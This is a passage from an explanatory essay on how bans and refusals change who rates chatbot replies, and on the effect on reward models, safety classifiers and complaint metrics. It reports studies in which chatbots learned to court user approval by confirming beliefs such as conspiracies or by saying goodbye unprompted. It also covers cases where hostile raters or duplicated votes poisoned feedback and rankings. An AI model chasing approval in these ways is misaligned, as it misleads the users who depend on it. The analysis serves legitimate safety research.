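| 15.6%, as after Reddit's Great Ban | 42% | −0.34 | 3% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |

The chatbot's usual behaviour hardly changes when 15.6% of the group is lost, but it reverses when three-quarters is lost. The change is abrupt because a weak penalty lets the chatbot strongly favour whichever reply scores higher. With $\beta$ at 1, its refusal rate would match the votes and rise from 40% to 52%. A company should therefore worry most about prompts on which its raters are nearly evenly split, since a small change in who votes can reverse the result.

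The example also assumes that the reward model can't tell the groups apart. If the novelist's prompts are recognisably those of a novelist, the reward model can learn that refusals are unpopular there and more welcome elsewhere. It can only do so while enough novelists remain to rate the replies. (Political opinions could shift a model in the same way if rival chatbots attracted politically different audiences.)

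Rankings based on real votes are also sensitive to this kind of change. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied about 100,000 votes from LMArena, a public site that ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model. When they added copies of genuine votes from a single language, up to about a tenth of the dataset, some of the 55 models rose by as many as 15 places. However, they chose the most favourable language for each model, so an ordinary change in audience would usually have a smaller effect.

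Judgements of harm also depend on whose ratings are counted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Some raters often gave very different scores to similar prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request worded differently. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

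The verdicts flipped because the inconsistent raters were also more permissive. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, though part of this gap may be an artefact, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 can hardly be inconsistent. It is unclear whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Even so, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could lose raters of either kind and see no change in the age, sex or politics of those who remained.

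### When user feedback pushes against safety

In the invented example, attrition made the next model stricter. But users' ratings can also push a model towards unsafe answers, as Meta found when it trained a chatbot on heart-shaped "Love" reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and they raised the share of replies with hearts in that sample so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

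The reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because people seldom love them. Han and colleagues found that removing unsafe examples from its training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped. They kept those examples and used a separate safety reward model, trained on expert judgements, to counteract the bias. A third reward model scored helpfulness.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

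| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions, despite the separate safety reward. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too, and the aggressive version sometimes did so when the user wasn't ending the conversation.

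*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, similarly found that users' thumbs-up ratings were above average for conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions, for example by confirming that someone was the target of a conspiracy. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such behaviour on 360 test prompts. Other training data can apparently weaken the effect of users' ratings without reversing it.

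Attrition therefore acts on feedback that is already biased. Live users as a whole may push a model to refuse less. When refusals drive away the people who dislike them most, that pressure weakens, and the next model may become stricter. Bans that mainly remove people who reward unsafe answers also weaken that pressure, but the company intended this effect. Closing a feature that supplied many of the ratings may change the model's tone more than its refusals. Love reactions were concentrated in a few areas such as personal writing and emotional attachment to the chatbot, so closing companion chat would remove many of them. The direction of the net effect has to be measured on each platform.

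### Misleading metrics

A company's complaint rate may miss these changes, because the overall rate can fall while every group of users grows more dissatisfied. On a hypothetical platform, 1% of 900 ordinary users and 30% of 100 sensitive-topic users complain each week, which makes 39 complaints, or 3.9% of all users. Half the sensitive-topic users then leave. The company makes its model stricter, and complaint rates rise by a fifth in both groups, to 1.2% and 36%. The overall rate still falls to about 3.0%, because sensitive-topic users are now a smaller share of the total.

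The platform now gets about 29 complaints a week from 950 users, or 3.0%. Its complaint rate has fallen by more than a fifth, although both groups are more annoyed than before. A manager who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the stricter model was popular and tighten it again. The number of flagged requests can mislead in the same way, because it drops when the people who sent them leave, even if the model handles those requests no better.

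A user's departure can also be recorded in the training data as a success. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small model shopped in an online store on behalf of simulated customers. A second model scored each customer's reaction to select which attempts to train on. One customer wanted men's loafers, and the model bought nothing. The customer replied "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The second model gave this the top score, so the failed attempt was added to the training data.

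Three of the five runs collapsed after one to three such lessons on the first night. In these runs the model mostly stopped buying anything, and its test score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100, compared with about 13 for an untrained model. None of the three recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for runs that learned from the true outcomes.

An improved version of the second model first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and departures as successes, down from 15.8%. One of the five runs still collapsed. The other four did well for two weeks and then declined, possibly because clear verdicts were so rare that the model had little to learn from.

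Kongsilp designed the simulated customers' behaviour, and the model learned from no more than six attempts on its first night, so a single mistake could dominate its training. A commercial chatbot wouldn't collapse because of one polite novelist. But if its system regularly counts polite departures as successes, more data will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Companies that infer satisfaction from the end of a conversation should check how their software classifies "never mind, thanks" after a refusal.

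Users sometimes sincerely approve of a failure because they can't see it. In the customer-service simulation, customers couldn't check whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and 80% of the conversations accepted as training examples were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent. Losing a novelist's rating of a battle scene therefore hurts the company more than losing a rating from someone who asked about a drug interaction. The novelist can judge the scene by reading it, but the other user may be grateful for a wrong answer.

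A change in who rates conversations can also make a metric look worse. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found a rise in the share with signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or decisions. A shift between topics couldn't fully explain this, since the rate also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common. But the study couldn't separate a real increase from a change in who was rating. For instance, as the model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, and the other conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings.

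### The case for removing hostile users

Some of the people an intervention drives away give ratings that no company should train on. Raters who make honest mistakes err in different directions, and many of their errors cancel out. Someone who deliberately rewards abuse, or marks dangerous text as safe, pushes the model in the same direction every time. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that even a single ordinary user's prompts and votes could lastingly change the behaviour of a model trained on user feedback.

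In August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Ju, Xu and colleagues measured the damage from hostile users. For *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they used examples labelled by simulated users to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half were hostile and reversed 80% of their labels. Removing the bad data perfectly lowered it to 8%. The remaining difference came from having fewer examples, so in this experiment losing data did much less harm than keeping bad data.

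The best real filter in the study reduced the error rate to 12%. It compared each person's labels with predictions from models trained on other examples, discarded all labels from people who disagreed with the predictions too often, and then discarded suspicious labels from everyone else. Only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it was meant to catch, but it was still well worth using. When all the users were honest, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

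Hostile and careless users were also common in practice. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes Meta's public chatbot, which was meant to keep learning from its conversations, with filters of this kind to reduce the influence of malicious feedback. Ju and colleagues report that paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages in a set of its conversations to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

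This is a strong case for removing data from people who mislabel replies on purpose, but a weaker one for removing data from other users whom a safety intervention might exclude. Companies usually ban people for what they ask, but the damage in these experiments came from how people labelled replies. Someone can make an unacceptable request and still rate the reply honestly. Filters based on disagreement also can't distinguish dishonesty from an unusual but sincere opinion. If most raters dislike graphic battle scenes, a novelist who approves of them will look much like someone who mislabels on purpose.

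Developers can sometimes use hostile ratings instead of discarding them. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, had several users rate each message and used a statistical model to infer the correct labels from the pattern of their answers. This worked well even when most users were hostile, provided the hostile users were consistent. A person who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who always gives the right answer, once the analyst knows which is which. However, the method needs several ratings of the same message, and ordinary chatbot logs usually have at most one.

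### What safety classifiers lose

A classifier that detects harmful requests needs examples of them, including ones that are hard to recognise. In the hardest case that Ju and colleagues tested, hostile users sent only unsafe text that was difficult to spot, and always labelled it safe. Using all the data gave an error rate of 21%, and none of the filters lowered it. Removing every message from suspicious users raised it to 38%. Part of the reason may be that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of unsafe text that was difficult to spot.

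Perfect removal brought the error rate down to 5%. But the test messages were ordinary, so this result doesn't show whether the classifier could still recognise the difficult messages after losing every example of them. A company can make the same mistake if it bans its most inventive offenders and then tests its classifier on the users who remain.

Bans also lower the share of an unchanged classifier's flags that are correct. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. If a wave of bans cuts the harmful share of conversations from 1% to 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from about 62% to about 14%.

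| In a sample of 10,000 conversations | Before the bans | After the bans |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 14% |

The bans have greatly reduced harm on the platform. But about six in seven flags are now for innocent people, including some novelists. If the company keeps the same cut-off and acts automatically on every flag, most of its further interventions will be mistakes.

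Checking the classifier also becomes harder. With 100 harmful conversations in the sample, the company can estimate the share the classifier catches to within about 8 percentage points, but with ten the margin is roughly 25 points, so a serious decline could go unnoticed. The few remaining offenders are probably also better at avoiding detection, which would make the true share lower than the 80% measured before the bans.

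Where its policies allow, a company can keep examples from banned accounts and use them to train the classifier but not the chatbot. These examples will go out of date as people find new ways to disguise harmful requests. Experts can write new ones, but they may not think of everything real offenders try.

### Estimating the net effect

A company can use ratings it collected before the intervention to estimate how much the missing users matter. It would train one reward model on all the ratings and a second without the ratings of people who later left. It would also train several more, each with the same number of ratings removed at random, because any model may change when it has less data. All the models would then score the same pairs of refusals and answers, including some for prompts on subjects the departed users cared about.

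If the second model rates refusals higher than the randomly reduced models do, losing those particular people has probably made the next chatbot stricter, while a lower rating suggests the opposite. Some people would have left without an intervention, so the company should repeat the comparison using departures from an earlier, uneventful period and see how much larger the effect is after the intervention.

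The comparison can't recover the missing outcomes, since nobody rated answers that the old model refused to give. It also leaves out people who stayed but stopped raising certain subjects, unless the company removes their earlier ratings on those subjects. It should treat different kinds of departed users separately, with reviewers deciding whose requests were acceptable. Losing novelists might make the reward model stricter while losing dishonest raters makes it more accurate, and a combined figure could hide both effects.

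## Predicting the effect of repeated retraining on one platform

Comparing reward models trained with and without certain users' ratings shows how one wave of departures affects one model. That model may then drive more people away, and its successor still more. Whether the losses build up depends on how fast people leave, how fast others join, and how much worse the model gets for a group that supplies less data.

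Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, put these quantities into one equation. One of their examples was speech recognition, which makes more errors on minority accents. People with those accents give up on the product, and the next version learns from even fewer of them. For each group of users $k$, the equation gives the number to expect in the next round:

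$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\bigr) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $\theta^{(t)}$ is the model they use. The risk $R_k$ is the average error the group's members get from that model. The function $\nu$ gives the share of the group that stays at a given risk, and it falls as the risk rises. The number of new users who join the group each round is $b_k$. On a chatbot, over-refusals would count as errors.

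### How far a group shrinks

If retention stays constant, a group stops shrinking once as many people join as leave. That happens at $b_k/(1-\nu)$ users. Suppose 100 ordinary users and 10 sensitive-topic users join an invented platform every month. The platform keeps 90% of its ordinary users from one month to the next, so their number settles at 100/0.1 = 1,000. The size of the other group depends on its own retention:

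| Monthly retention of sensitive-topic users | Where their number settles | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10/0.1 = 100 | 100/1,100 = 9.1% |
| 80% | 10/0.2 = 50 | 50/1,050 = 4.8% |
| 70% | 10/0.3 ≈ 33 | 33/1,033 = 3.2% |

The first row describes the platform before a safety intervention. The second shows retention after the intervention has lowered it by ten points, a drop the company could measure by comparing affected users with similar unaffected ones. The third row shows a further ten-point drop, assuming that thinner data make the next model over-refuse more and that this drives away more users. Both links are plausible, but the size of the second drop is a guess.

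The group shrinks to its new level gradually. At 80% retention, it falls from 100 members to 90 in the first month, then to 82 and 76 in the next two, and it still has about 53 after a year. A company that checked after three months would see only half of the eventual loss.

The loop could continue past the third row. The group's share fell by 4.3 points between the first two rows, and the third row is based on the assumption that this drop lowered retention by ten points, or about 2.3 for each point of share. If that rate held, the next model would retain 66% of the group, and the group's share would settle at 2.9%. With the model after that, the share would fall to 2.8% and stay about there. New users keep the share from reaching zero. Even if every sensitive-topic user left after a month, the ten who had just joined would make up 1% of the platform. The share could fall to zero, however,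 if people stopped joining because they had heard that the chatbot wouldn't help them.

The losses get smaller partly because the same fall in retention removes a larger share of a loyal group's users. A one-point fall reduces a group's eventual number of users by 9% if its retention was 90%, but by only 3% if it was 70%. A company should therefore worry most about groups that rarely left before the intervention.

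### Why training for the average can shrink a minority

Developers usually train a model to lower its average error over all the data, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share. Suppose a change to the model would lower one group's error rate by a percentage point and raise another's by five. If the groups supply equal amounts of data, the average rises by two points and training avoids the change. If the first group supplies 90% of the data, the average falls by 0.4 points, so training favours the change.

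Hashimoto and colleagues showed in a simulation that such a trade-off can unbalance even a platform that starts out balanced. Two clusters of points represented two groups of users, and the model had to separate two classes of points with one straight line. The best line for each cluster classified only half of the other cluster's points correctly, but a compromise line was accurate for both. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more every round. The share of each group that stayed equalled the model's accuracy for that group.

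At first the model served both clusters about equally well. Then, by chance, slightly fewer samples came from the right-hand cluster, and the line tilted to suit the left-hand one. Accuracy fell for the right-hand cluster, more of its users quit, and the line tilted further. After 500 rounds, almost no samples came from the right-hand cluster.

The group's share of the platform collapsed more than its numbers did, because 1,000 people were still joining it every round. At 50% accuracy, it would settle at 2,000 users. A left-hand group with 99% accuracy would grow towards 100,000, leaving the first group with about 2% of the platform.

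The collapse was also slow, with the losing group's accuracy falling sharply only after about 300 rounds in most runs. At three new models a year, that would take a century. But the simulation began in balance, and any imbalance had to arise by chance. A safety intervention creates an imbalance at the start, so a real loop could develop faster.

Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to studying real users when they tested an autocomplete system. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers who copied out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, with suggestions from a small language model, and then said whether they would keep using such a system. From these answers, the researchers projected that about 70% of the minority group would stay under ordinary training, compared with 85% under a method meant to protect the worst-served users. However, the workers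 were typing assigned tweets, and the researchers did not follow them through successive models. The survey supports the link between quality and willingness to stay, but the rest of the loop was simulated.

### When a loss grows and when it settles

A group's loss of users grows from round to round only if people leave because of the model's quality, quality depends on the group's share of the data, and newcomers don't replace those who leave. The table shows what happens on the invented platform if each of these conditions fails, starting from the fall to 80% retention.

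| What breaks the loop | Where the share settles | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| People leave for another reason, such as an identity check | 4.8% | Departures rise after the intervention but don't change with new models |
| Quality doesn't depend on the group's share, perhaps because annotators cover its topics | 4.8% | The share falls, but over-refusal on a fixed set of prompts stays level from model to model |
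| Newcomers replace those who leave (20 a month instead of 10) | 9.1% | The group's size holds steady, but its accounts are newer and turnover is higher |

If all three conditions hold, the logs should show a repeating sequence. The group's share falls, the next model over-refuses more on the fixed prompts, and departures rise again soon after that model's release, including among people who joined after the original intervention. One sequence could be a coincidence, so the company should check whether ordinary users' departures rose at the same time.

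The prompts need to be held fixed because live conversations can make the weaker model look better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that draft emails. Both produce a usable reply to 90% of routine first requests. The better model's replies are so good that most of its users next ask for something difficult, while most of the weaker model's users send another routine request. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%, but the better model's overall success rate is lower, at 81.1% compared with 86.65%.

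Over-refusal rates can mislead in the same way. If novelists learn to ask a strict model only for place names, its measured over-refusal rate will fall even if the model is no less strict. The company may also fail to notice an improvement when it corrects the problem. Li points out that an experiment can miss an improvement at first if users learned under the old model not to ask for what the new one does better.

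### Fairness rules that don't match why people leave

A company might try to protect a group's share by requiring the model to treat all groups equally in some respect. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, tested this idea with the same retention equation. They considered models that suit a group better as its share grows and suit the other group worse. Under suitable starting conditions, they proved that once the shares begin to move, they keep moving in the same direction. If the retention rates settle, the final ratio of group $a$ to group $b$ is:

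$$\frac{b_a}{b_b}\times\frac{1-\nu_b}{1-\nu_a}$$

With 80% retention for sensitive-topic users and 90% for the rest, this gives 10/100 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.05, or one sensitive-topic user for every 20 others, which is the same 4.8% of the total.

Zhang and colleagues compared four rules for a model that accepts or rejects people from two groups by a score: using the same cut-off for both groups, equalising the rate of wrongful acceptances, equalising the rate of all acceptances, and equalising average error. When errors drove people away, only equalising average error kept each group's share of users in line with its share of newcomers. Under the other three rules, one group came to dominate the simulated platform, in some cases even when the other had more newcomers.

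Equalising refusal rates across a chatbot's user groups could fail for the same reason. Suppose the company meets this target by giving novelists vague battle scenes instead of refusals. If novelists leave because they can't use the scenes, they will keep leaving even though the company reports equal refusal rates. The company needs to find out why people leave before it chooses what to equalise.

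Even under the right rule, a company could equalise errors by making the chatbot worse for ordinary users. Keeping the groups in proportion to their arrivals would also not help people who never sign up because of an identity check.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Departures are only one way a model's decisions can change later data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five feedback loops, which can operate at the same time, in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The last column applies their scheme to chatbots.

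| Loop | What the decision changes | Possible example on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is present | A novelist leaves after a refusal |
| Individual | What people are really like | A novelist loses interest in writing battles |
| Feature | What the system can observe about them | A novelist rewords a request to look harmless |
| Model | Which outcomes reach the training data | A refused request gets no rating |
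| Outcome | The outcome itself | A refusal provokes a jailbreak attempt, so the user looks hostile |

The outcome loop is easy to overlook. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky. The higher rate makes default more likely, and a default then seems to confirm the lender's prediction. A company could be making the same mistake if it counts jailbreak attempts after refusals as evidence that it was right to refuse, since the refusals may have prompted the attempts.

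They also simulated a sampling loop on a video platform. Of its 1,000 users, 496 belonged to one group and 504 to another that was less interested in a particular video. When the system didn't recommend the video to a user, that user left and a newcomer took their place. Newcomers came from the two groups in proportion to the current mix, as if people preferred to join others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, the second group had shrunk to 89 users, and the mix then remained stable.

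The rule for newcomers probably explains little of this fall, though it looks like the cause of a spiral. The platform was mostly sorting people by an interest they already had. Given the simulated spread of interests, about 91% of the first group would have liked the video enough to stay, but only about 9% of the second. The share should therefore have ended up much the same even if equal numbers of newcomers had come from each group.

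The 89 who stayed were the members of their group who most resembled the other group. If the company tried to correct the data afterwards by counting their ratings several times to stand in for the people who left, it would be repeating the opinions of the members least like those people.

Feedback can also correct errors. In another simulation, the system began by underestimating the second group's interests, and users' later clicks gradually removed the bias. A chatbot that wrongly treated a novelist as risky could recover in a similar way, but only if it kept answering some requests and the company recorded that the results were harmless.

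### Narrowing and departure in recommender systems

Another problem is that recommender systems can change what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item rose slightly after each click and fell each time they ignored it. The system showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. Under four of the five selection methods tested, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five. The exception was choosing items at random. The best remedies were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones to the pool.

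Chatbots are partly protected from this kind of narrowing because users choose the subject. Someone who has discussed recipes for a month can still ask for a scene with a cavalry charge, whereas someone using a recommender can only click on what it shows. Consistent refusals remove much of that protection, because the novelist who asks for the scene never gets one to react to.

Random exploration can permanently lose users if they leave when disappointed. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, worked out the best strategy for a system facing this risk. In their example, 40% of arriving users are of type X and 60% are of type Y, but the system can't tell which type a user is. It can show articles from either of two categories, and anyone who doesn't click leaves at once.

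| | Type X clicks | Type Y clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

The best strategy is to begin with category 2, which is safer for an unknown user, and switch to category 1 at around the seventh recommendation. By then type X's share of the remaining users has risen from 40% to about 44%, and these users are likely to stay much longer if they see category 1. Switching gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user over always showing category 2 in this example. The change in the mix of users is more relevant here. It occurs within a single session, before any retraining, so a chatbot that learns mainly from long conversations will learn most from the people its early replies happened to suit.

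### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change the data on which their developers later judge them. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model again. Their main result is that repeated retraining reaches such a point if:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

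Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the training loss curves around its best setting, and $\beta$ how much the slope of the loss changes with the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title, explains that each round's improvement has to outweigh the disturbance the new model causes. Large neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions about the loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's retraining will settle, but it doesn't imply that the retraining will diverge either.

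Retraining can also settle on a prediction that isn't the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the bias is 0.2 plus a tenth of the predicted bias. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.22, and settles at about 0.222. A prediction of 0.25 would have a lower average error, because predicting a larger bias makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Retraining doesn't reach 0.25 because each round treats the existing data as fixed.

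On the invented platform, a model could likewise suit its current users very well because most of the novelists had left. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) simulated departing users within this framework. Group sizes settled at a more uneven split under ordinary retraining than under the fairness-adjusted versions.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a reason to be more optimistic. Hardt divides the outcome that a model learns to predict into a part the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality, and a part it causes, such as the extra views from a prominent position. Even if clicks are 90% due to position and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining eventually ranks videos by quality. In the simplest version, the first model's influence shrinks by a tenth each round, so about a third of it remains after ten rounds. Jiang and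 colleagues found narrowing under a different assumption. Their simulated user's interests grew with exposure, so there was no fixed quality for the system to find.

Hardt's proof also holds however much the mix of cases changes, provided every kind of case still appears. A sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data learns the best answer to each case separately, so it would learn the same thing about battle scenes whether they made up 9% or 3% of the data. The straight line in the two-cluster simulation couldn't fit each group separately, because adjusting it for one group also moved it for the other.

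A large chatbot is much closer to the flexible model than to the straight-line model, so there is good reason to doubt that a modest fall in a group's share will do much harm. But the chatbot's data are limited, and the guarantee fails if a kind of request disappears. A change in who rates the replies is a different problem from a change in the mix of prompts. If novelists leave and other people rate the remaining battle scenes, retraining may still converge, but on the tastes of the people who stayed.

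### How much of this applies to chatbots

The recommenders in these studies learn from clicks or similar reactions, so their users supply nearly all the evidence about what to show. Chatbot developers also use annotators, synthetic data and written policies on what to refuse. The effect of annotators is the easiest to estimate. Suppose only part of the invented platform's training data on sensitive topics comes from live users, and the extra loss of retention shrinks in proportion to that share.

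| Share of the relevant data from live users | Retention settles at | Group's share settles at |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 2.8% |
| Half | 74% | 3.7% |
| A quarter | 77% | 4.2% |
| None | 80% | 4.8% |

When a quarter of the data comes from live users, the intervention directly removes 4.3 points and repeated retraining removes only another 0.6. For a company that relies mainly on paid comparisons, the initial departures are therefore likely to matter much more than any later effect of retraining. This holds only if annotators work on the prompts that departed users would have sent. If the company takes prompts from its current logs instead, annotators will also see fewer battle scenes.

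Synthetic data may delay the feedback loop more than they weaken it. Hardt analyses a language model trained each round on a mixture of fresh human text and text from the previous model. If 20% of the mixture is fresh, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a fifth per round, leaving about 11% of it after ten rounds. The model eventually matches the human text as long as every round includes a steady share of it. So synthetic data from a chatbot's predecessor will preserve the old behaviour for a while, but the model will still drift towards whatever the remaining users supply.

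Results from Meta's social chatbots are a useful check on the more alarming simulations. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta repeatedly retrained the chatbots on user traffic while annotators looked for false refusals, and the false-refusal rate ended well below where it began. The figures can't rule out that users who raise sensitive topics left, but they show that repeated retraining on live traffic doesn't have to make a chatbot steadily stricter.

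A written policy can keep refusals steady as the mix of users changes, as long as the company doesn't revise it in response to the same skewed data. If complaints fall because the novelists left, and managers respond by tightening the rules, they may drive away more users even without retraining the model. They could repeat this mistake each time they review the complaint figures.

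## Accounting for users who move to rival models

When the novelist gives up on one chatbot and takes the battle scenes to another, the first company loses prompts and ratings that the second company gains. The first company's logs show only that someone stopped writing, and they would look the same if the novelist had abandoned the book. The company loses the same training data for its next model either way, but the novelist loses much less if another chatbot helps. Banning someone who wants real instructions for violence also prevents less harm if a rival supplies them. Kireyev's method can't distinguish switching chatbots from quitting altogether either, since it doesn't follow people after they abandon a conversation.

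A user whose request is refused by one company's model may easily find another company's model that will answer it. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 18 models on biological research prompts, found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though the 95% interval was wide, at roughly 6 to 78. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.4% of the most harmless prompts.

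### People who use several assistants

Many people already have a second assistant to turn to. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, weighted to match the country's AI users. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Google's Gemini. Those figures add up to 163%, so at least 63% must have used both.

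Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% divided their tasks between assistants. Zou measured this by asking which assistant people mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including coding, creative work and companionship, and counting those who named at least two. This would miss a novelist who wrote dialogue with one chatbot and battles with another, because both tasks are creative work.

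Businesses seem to divide their use among models less. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that a growing share of firms used several models but most still concentrated their use on one.

A company's share of users can also differ greatly from its share of a particular kind of request. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of the people in Zou's survey but for 33% of those who used AI for coding. A permissive chatbot with few users could likewise collect much of the market's data on violent fiction.

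The number of lost accounts is a poor guide to the number of lost conversations, because some users keep their accounts but take certain conversations elsewhere. Suppose 100 sensitive-topic users each have ten conversations a month, four on sensitive topics. After a safety intervention, 15 people leave and another 40 stay but take their sensitive conversations to rival models. The company records 15% attrition, but its sensitive conversations fall from 400 to 180 a month, a loss of 55%.

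The company can see that fall if it tracks topics, but it can't tell whether the 40 people moved their requests or gave them up. To find out, it would have to ask a sample of current and former users which other models they use and for what. People with harmful purposes are unlikely to answer honestly, so a survey will mainly help the company learn about users like the novelist.

Researchers should also find out why users moved to rival models, because refusals are only one possible reason. When Zou offered people hypothetical subscription plans, their choices implied that they would pay $9.45 a month to keep human reviewers out of conversations about non-sensitive tasks and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Someone might therefore take a medical question to another service for privacy, even if the first chatbot would have answered it.

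### How refusals steer people between models

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used paired votes from LMArena to estimate how refusals affect users' choice between language models. They fitted a discrete choice model, which assumes that users pick the option they value most. An option's value depends on features the researcher can measure, such as quality and the risk of a refusal, plus a random part. From many choices, researchers can infer how much each feature matters, then calculate what people would choose if a feature changed. Kireyev and Vitorino's model covers both whether a user makes a safe or a risky request and which language model the user prefers, given that it might refuse.

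The proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares, but they refused more often. That left room for lower-quality open models to compete for risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino concluded that if regulators required every model to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary models.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A proprietary model's answers are worth 2 to the user, an open model's are worth 1, and a refusal is worth 0. Each model's expected value is the worth of its answer times the probability that it answers. The logistic function converts the difference between the two expected values into a share of choices, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

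| Requests | Proprietary model refuses | Open model refuses | Proprietary model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Risky, separate policies | 60% | 10% | 48% |
| Risky, both strict | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Risky, both lenient | 10% | 10% | 71% |

The open model gets slightly more than half of the risky requests only because it refuses less often. If both models used the same policy, whichever of the two it was, most of these requests would go to the better model.

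These shares count votes by LMArena users, who don't have to pay for the models they prefer or keep using them. On an ordinary service, saved conversations, habits and subscriptions give people reasons to stay, so the votes probably exaggerate how often refusals make people switch companies. The exaggeration may be smaller for people who already use two assistants, since they can paste a refused prompt into the other one. A shared policy would also be hard to enforce on open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to refuse less.

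Stricter safety demands on large companies can also help smaller rivals by reducing how much data a newcomer needs. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) analyses an established company and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model, partly for performance and partly for safety. The established company has more to lose from a scandal, so it must devote more of its data to safety. With settings based on language models, the newcomer needs as much data as the established company to match its performance while the established company's dataset is small. Once that dataset is larger, a tenfold increase in its size raises the newcomer's requirement only about 5.6-fold, and eventually the requirement stops growing.

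Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that newcomers gain this advantage by being less safe, which could produce a "race to the bottom for safety". Their result depends on the assumptions that safety training reduces performance somewhat and that both companies draw their data from the same population. If users whose requests were refused moved to the newcomer, its advantage would be even larger on the topics they cared about.

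### When several companies retrain at once

On a single platform, a group that gets poor service may shrink, and the next model may serve it even worse. If there are several companies, the group can move to one that serves it better, and that company's next model will learn from the group's data. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) works out where this process ends. In its model, each group of users gradually shifts towards the services that make fewer errors for it, while each company retrains to reduce the average error among its current users. Neither users nor companies plan ahead, and the companies don't know which group a user belongs to.

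The result depends on the total error across the market:

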